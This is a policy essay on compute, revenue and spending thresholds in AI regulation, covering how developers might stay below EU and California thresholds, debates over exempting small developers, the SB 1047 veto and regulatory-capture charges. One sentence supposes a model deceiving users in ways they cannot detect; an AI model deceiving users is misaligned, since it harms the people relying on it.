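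Neither finding shows why the work moved. Large firms may have contracted it out to save on wages, or specialists may have been better at it. The entry of small firms doesn't measure illness either.

Company structure raises the same problem. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes an analysis of 7,400 American businesses owned by 67 chemical groups. "Hide" implies a motive, but a factory may be a separate company because the group bought it.

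*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) comes closer to isolating a cause. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company is generally not responsible for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution just because it owns the subsidiary. Some regional courts already took that view, while others had held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave parents new protection only in some regions. The study compares how pollution changed in those regions and in the rest.

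Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries of newly protected parents. Akey and Appel traced the increase to the less solvent subsidiaries and to lower spending on pollution control, and found no sign that production had changed. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, called the study careful and reported that production-related pollution control fell by 15% to 17%. The comparison assumes that emissions would otherwise have followed the same trend in both sets of regions. The subsidiaries already existed, so the study shows that protected parents took less care, but it doesn't show that they created companies to gain protection.

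Texas tried the reverse in 2001, when it required oil and gas producers to buy coverage for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums partly on a producer's finances and safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared how small and large producers responded. Small producers cut output, and their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some expensive drilling, which may have done more harm than good, stopped altogether.

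This is good evidence that some small producers had been profitable partly because others bore the risk of their accidents. The improvement may have come from producers drilling more carefully or from the riskiest producers drilling less. Both reduce harm, but only the first means that the remaining firms behaved better. Insurers also had a safety record for each producer, and few AI developers could offer one.

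### How could AI developers avoid the rules?

No published count shows AI models bunching below a computation threshold, and there are too few models for a good test. Suppose 30 models were within a factor of two of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and 20 of them were below it. Even if each model were equally likely to fall on either side, at least 20 would fall below the threshold about one time in 20. Most developers also don't publish how much computation they used to train their models.

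A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but California's SB 53 gives no one a similar power over models below its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a developer that had used 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> might report a figure below the threshold, much as French firms declared 49 employees. There is no documented case of a developer doing either. A limited budget or a shortage of chips would also keep a model below the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly a third of the EU threshold, came out more than six months before the EU duties began, while American export controls restricted China's supply of chips.

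Training a model in stages could also keep a developer below a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could take a model trained below the threshold, add new untrained parts and train only those. Each stage could be below the threshold, but the EU and California both add up the compute from every stage when one developer does them all.

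But the technique can also save computation. The paper reports that expanded models matched ordinary ones using about half the computation. A model that would normally need 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP might then need only 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the threshold even when the computation from every stage is counted. Firms would have enough reason to use the technique without any law, because it would halve the cost of training.

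Distillation leaves a wider gap, because the EU doesn't count the computation used to train the larger model and SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. The technique is common, and DeepSeek openly released small models trained on R1's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also used answers from OpenAI's models. That dispute was about OpenAI's terms of use, not a legal threshold, and distillation appeals to firms mainly because it is cheap.

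A developer can also use more computation when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or running many copies at once. The computation thresholds don't count this, though the Commission could still designate a model because of what it can do. OpenAI has sold models that reason at length since September 2024, and its main rivals followed. They had an obvious commercial reason, because longer reasoning produces better answers.

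Splitting a company into separate legal entities works less well, because California and the EU both count linked companies when they measure a company's size. A company that a laboratory funds but doesn't control might still escape California's count. No laboratory is known to have set one up for this purpose, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor instead brought a smaller developer into a large group.

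Counting affiliates' revenue determines which duties a developer has, but it doesn't make the parent company pay for an accident. A group could still put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. If that subsidiary behaved like the polluting subsidiaries Akey and Appel studied, it would spend less on safety.

Withholding a product is the only form of avoidance with a clear documented case. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next model for both images and text from the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. When it released such models that September, the licence excluded companies based in the EU. This avoidance was lawful and open. But Meta's main dispute with European regulators was over using people's posts as training data, so it was avoiding data-protection law more than AI safety rules. Meta may also have made the announcement to put pressure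 on lawmakers.

The EU partly closes this route. A company that builds an excluded model into a product sold in the EU counts as the model's provider, even if the company is a start-up that had no part in training the model.

### When progress overtakes a threshold

A developer can end up below a compute threshold without trying to avoid the rules. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in December 2023. If the same pace continued, by December 2026 a developer could match the performance of a 2023 model trained at that threshold with about 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a twenty-third as much.

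Meanwhile, more developers have crossed the threshold as their budgets have grown. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering models that are no longer exceptional while missing newer ones that can do more with less computation.

Deliberate avoidance should leave a different pattern in the data than more efficient training. American companies clustered below $75 million only after the exemption gave them a reason to. If AI developers were avoiding the EU's threshold, models sold in Europe should cluster just below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from the time the law was agreed, and the cluster should move if the Commission changed the threshold. More efficient training would reduce the computation used by models of every size and wouldn't create a cluster at any legal threshold.

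Disguised size and real differences in size also need different remedies. Counting all stages of training together, or including affiliates' revenue, can stop a developer from disguising its size, but has no effect on one that really needs less computation. To cover that developer, lawmakers have to lower the threshold or measure something else, such as what the model can do. In the EU, the Commission can itself change the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

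## Should small developers be exempt?

Any threshold exempts the developers below it, whether or not they are there on purpose. People take roughly four positions on whether it should. Investors in start-ups want small companies exempted because compliance would cost them too much. California's governor argued in 2024 that rules should depend on the risk, whatever the size of the model. Two American researchers would regulate the biggest companies themselves instead of trying to define dangerous models. The fourth position, found in much existing law, is to keep the duty for everyone but give small firms simpler paperwork, lower fines or more time.

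### Leave small companies alone

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm known as a16z, has made this case more loudly than anyone. In 2024 it had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. That August it wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his AI safety bill, SB 1047. a16z (2024) argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such duties, while start-ups have to hire expensive outside lawyers. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that the aim was a level playing field, not special favours.

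The economic argument is older. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, assumed that a rule's cost to a firm has a fixed part *F* and a part that grows with the firm's size *S*, while its benefit depends entirely on size. If each unit of size adds *α* to the cost and *β* to the benefit, regulating a firm does more harm than good when

*S* < *F* / (*β* − *α*).

Suppose a product's safety assessment costs €200,000 plus €0.10 per user, and prevents €0.50 of expected harm per user. The assessment is then worth requiring only for products with more than 500,000 users.

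Bradford considered the view of another law professor, Richard Pierce, that small firms cause more than their share of harm. This would lower the size below which firms should be exempt, but it wouldn't eliminate the case for an exemption, because the benefit of regulating a firm still shrinks towards zero as the firm gets smaller, while the fixed cost of compliance stays the same.

He was less sure about exempting small firms once he counted the costs of an exemption. Regulators have to check who qualifies, firms have to work out whether they do, and some stay small to remain exempt. Merging can also be better than exempting. In his example, five small firms would each spend 100 to comply and prevent 90 of harm, so regulating them separately costs more than the harm it prevents. One merged firm would spend 350 and prevent 450. If merging costs 50, society comes out 50 ahead. But the cost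 of merging has to include any loss from weaker competition, which is what start-up investors are worried about.

In Bradford's formula, size means whatever the rule's benefit depends on, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or emissions for a pollution limit. For AI safety, it would be the harm a model could do, so his argument supports exempting low-risk models better than exempting companies with few staff.

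Appenzeller and Perault (2025), writing for the investment firm a16z, argue for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They say start-ups have to spend heavily on training to compete, so a threshold based on computation or training cost treats them like large companies, whereas a company with high revenue can afford lawyers. Training cost can also be hard to attribute. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million, the cost could be counted as either $10 million or $50 million. Appenzeller and Perault thought a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold would catch too many start-ups, and that a Texan one set at $100 billion would probably separate them from the large companies. The Texan threshold would also exempt the imaginary San Francisco lab with $20 billion in revenue.

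### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the final bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million.

The developer of a covered model would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It would also have had to anticipate how other people might alter the model and take reasonable care over those copies, so a small fine-tuner would have had no such duties of its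 own.

Wiener said the dollar amounts would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The investors replied that even early-stage start-ups "routinely" spent more than $100 million on training. But their evidence was that many start-ups had raised that much, which doesn't show how much they spent on computation for any one model. The investors were right about fine-tuning, because the draft they had read set no minimum cost for it, and lawmakers added the $10 million minimum later.

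Cheaper computing would have narrowed the bill's reach, although they also warned that progress would soon bring many start-ups under it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation figures, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. If the price of computing halved, a training run that used to cost $150 million would cost $75 million and no longer be covered. Only developers who kept spending more would have stayed covered.

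Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

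Newsom's 2024 objection about small models supports covering more of them, so it is an odd reason to cover no models at all. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computation threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. By his own argument, SB 53 leaves out even more. It differs mostly in placing a lighter burden on the companies it does cover. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the vetoed bill as mostly requiring developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That description fits SB 53 better, because SB 53 has no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

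### Regulate the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, proposes making the company, rather than the model, the main trigger for regulation. Its sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. These companies would have to answer for their risky activities as a whole, including how they guard their secrets and vet their staff.

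Some critics of compute thresholds think training computation is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering and beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. The bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Computation is also hard to count. A law has to say whether to include the computation used for failed training runs and for generating artificial training data, and two states may give different answers.

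Some dangers extend beyond any one model. A spy might steal a training method. Two of a developer's models could also be dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge. A law could instead apply only once a model shows dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't favour regulating uses either. If a model deceives people, its users usually can't detect the problem, let alone fix it. Rules on use also apply to far more businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required an employer to write an impact assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advert.

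A company could try to split its research budget among subsidiaries to qualify for an exemption. Banking and labour law already treat linked companies as one in some cases, and so few companies work at the frontier that a sudden split would be easy to notice.

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise a harder problem, which is that models well behind the frontier may one day be good enough to help many people make biological weapons. A rule for the biggest spenders wouldn't cover those models. The two write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate them. They would spend heavily on making society more resilient, partly by using frontier models for defence.

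### Keep the duty and lighten it

Under what Bradford calls tiering, smaller firms face fewer requirements. His example is a law on access for disabled people that requires lifts, flashing alarms and Braille signs in large buildings, alarms and signs in medium-sized ones, and only signs in the smallest. Each tier has a fixed cost, so he still expected some firms to be too small even for the lightest tier.

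Some critics of disclosure rules would accept a lighter version. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that many proposed rules would overwhelm start-ups while telling users little, and calls for a kind of transparency that start-ups could manage.

A shorter form makes compliance cheaper, while a lower fine, like the EU's for SMEs, only weakens the reason to comply. If the aim is to help small firms comply, shortening the form is the better first step, as long as it still requires the tests that matter.

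Extra time to comply can also help small firms, but only if they get more of it than large firms, as they did under the American meat rule. The EU's 2026 changes gave companies of every size the same extra time for high-risk systems.

Those changes satisfied few people. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry called the EU's wider campaign to cut red tape too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. Politico had spoken to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. A manager at the chemicals company Ineos said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules, and an official at the lobby group BusinessEurope said the effort to reduce burdens was "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks. They were talking about a dozen or so bills on subjects from farming to defence, so their complaints are weak evidence of how AI start-ups view their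 new paperwork.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly delayed its requirements. The digital-rights groups have a point about this delay. Until December 2027, the high-risk rules won't protect someone whom recruitment software wrongly rejects, however large the company that made the software.

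### Who would each rule cover?

The table applies four possible triggers to five imaginary developers. The first two are assumed to have spent more than $100 million on computation for their models.

| Developer | SB 1047 | Revenue over $500 million | Research spending over $1 billion | High-risk use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab with $20 billion in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only if it sells a high-risk product |
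| New laboratory with no sales, spending $2 billion a year on research and training with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Model maker with 20 staff, training with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a frontier model | Exempt, but the original developer must take care | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Start-up selling recruitment software | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

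The new laboratory could build one of the most capable models in the world before it had a customer, so a test based on revenue alone would miss it. None of the triggers puts a duty on the hobbyist. Newsom's test of a system's actual risks might, but he doesn't explain in his message how a regulator would measure those risks.

### How much harm can a small developer do?

Exempting small developers adds little risk if they can't do severe harm, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach assumes that the worst new dangers appear first at the frontier. Epoch AI's work on training efficiency gives a rough idea of how soon small developers could match a frontier model. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as it did up to 2023, a small developer could match a $100 million model for $12.5 million after two years and $4.4 million after three, even if chips got no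 cheaper.

On those figures, Newsom's worry is premature when each new generation of models appears but reasonable a few years later. But Epoch AI measured performance on language, not the ability to cause a disaster. Society may also be better prepared by the time small developers catch up. Someone who fine-tunes released weights doesn't have to wait to catch up, although Williams and colleagues found few confirmed cases of harm from modified models.

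Kaplow, in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm partly because the exemption draws harmful activity to them. This kind of shift seems to have happened in the Texas oil industry before producers had to buy cover for their accidents, but no one has documented it among AI developers.

### Is the cost mostly fixed?

The investors' case depends on compliance costing a small company nearly as much as a large one. Trebbi and colleagues found a lighter burden among the smallest American firms, but they attributed it mostly to exemptions. Years before, Bradford had warned about comparing large firms under the full rule with small firms under a weaker rule or none. The result therefore doesn't show that small firms can comply cheaply with a rule that does apply to them.

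The GDPR, which has hardly any exemptions, raised the cost of data about twice as much for the smallest firms as for the largest. Mert Demirer, one of the economists who found this, said lawmakers might want to exempt firms by size, according to Walsh's *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use*. The Mercatus Center's *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* reports that a 10% increase in an industry's regulatory restrictions goes with about 0.5% fewer small firms, but no similar change among large ones. The effect is small, and other changes in heavily regulated industries might explain it.

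None of this research covers the cost of AI safety duties, and the burden depends heavily on which companies have them. Suppose a safety protocol and a yearly audit cost $2 million. That would put a start-up with €2 million in turnover out of business, but it would be less than 2% of what a company under SB 1047 had spent on computation for a single model. The fixed-cost argument is a good reason not to require a frontier lab's paperwork from a five-person company, but a weak one against a bill with a threshold of $100 million in computation costs.

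### Do exempt companies grow into the rules?

An exemption is easier to defend if it is temporary. The French firms that understated their size kept growing about as fast as the others, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the threshold affected the size they reported more than their plans to grow.

When a French firm outgrows an exemption in labour law, its whole workforce gains the protection. An AI developer that outgrows its exemption has to follow the rules for new models, but if it has already released the weights of an earlier model, copies of that model stay in circulation and remain exempt.

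The French research is also a poor guide to whether AI safety rules are worth having. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* says that workers placed little value on the extra regulations that larger firms had to follow. That is useful evidence about rules meant to benefit workers. But AI safety rules mostly protect people who neither work for the company nor buy from it, so its wages and sales wouldn't show how much those people value the protection.

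### Do frontier labs gain from rules they support?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks also said the company was to blame for a "frenzy" of state laws that was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

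Clark replied that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard (Gizmodo, *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also rejected the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

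Critics had also said that big AI companies were backing SB 1047 for their own gain. But OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic became more favorable only after lawmakers adopted its suggestions. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an essay from the bill's supporters, treats this as proof that the critics were wrong. It is good evidence that the big companies weren't plotting together, but one company could still have hoped to gain from a bill its rivals disliked.

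A better reply to the concern that safety laws will crush small companies is that the main duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That makes it hard for these laws to shut out smaller rivals. A start-up that grew past the threshold would have to cover the cost of complying, but by then it could afford to.

A rule can benefit large labs without hurting smaller developers if it requires only what the large labs already do. The frontier labs already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, so they had to change little to comply. That doesn't show that they wrote the law or that a stricter one would have passed without their support.

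The same question now arises in Washington. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Few start-ups could match OpenAI's access to lawmakers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company's blueprint came out on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

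Officials are also considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer. As Lawfare describes the idea, developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, while defenders say careful governance design could prevent this. Small developers behind the frontier would presumably be exempt, so rules too lenient on the frontier labs would be a greater danger than rules too strict for their rivals.
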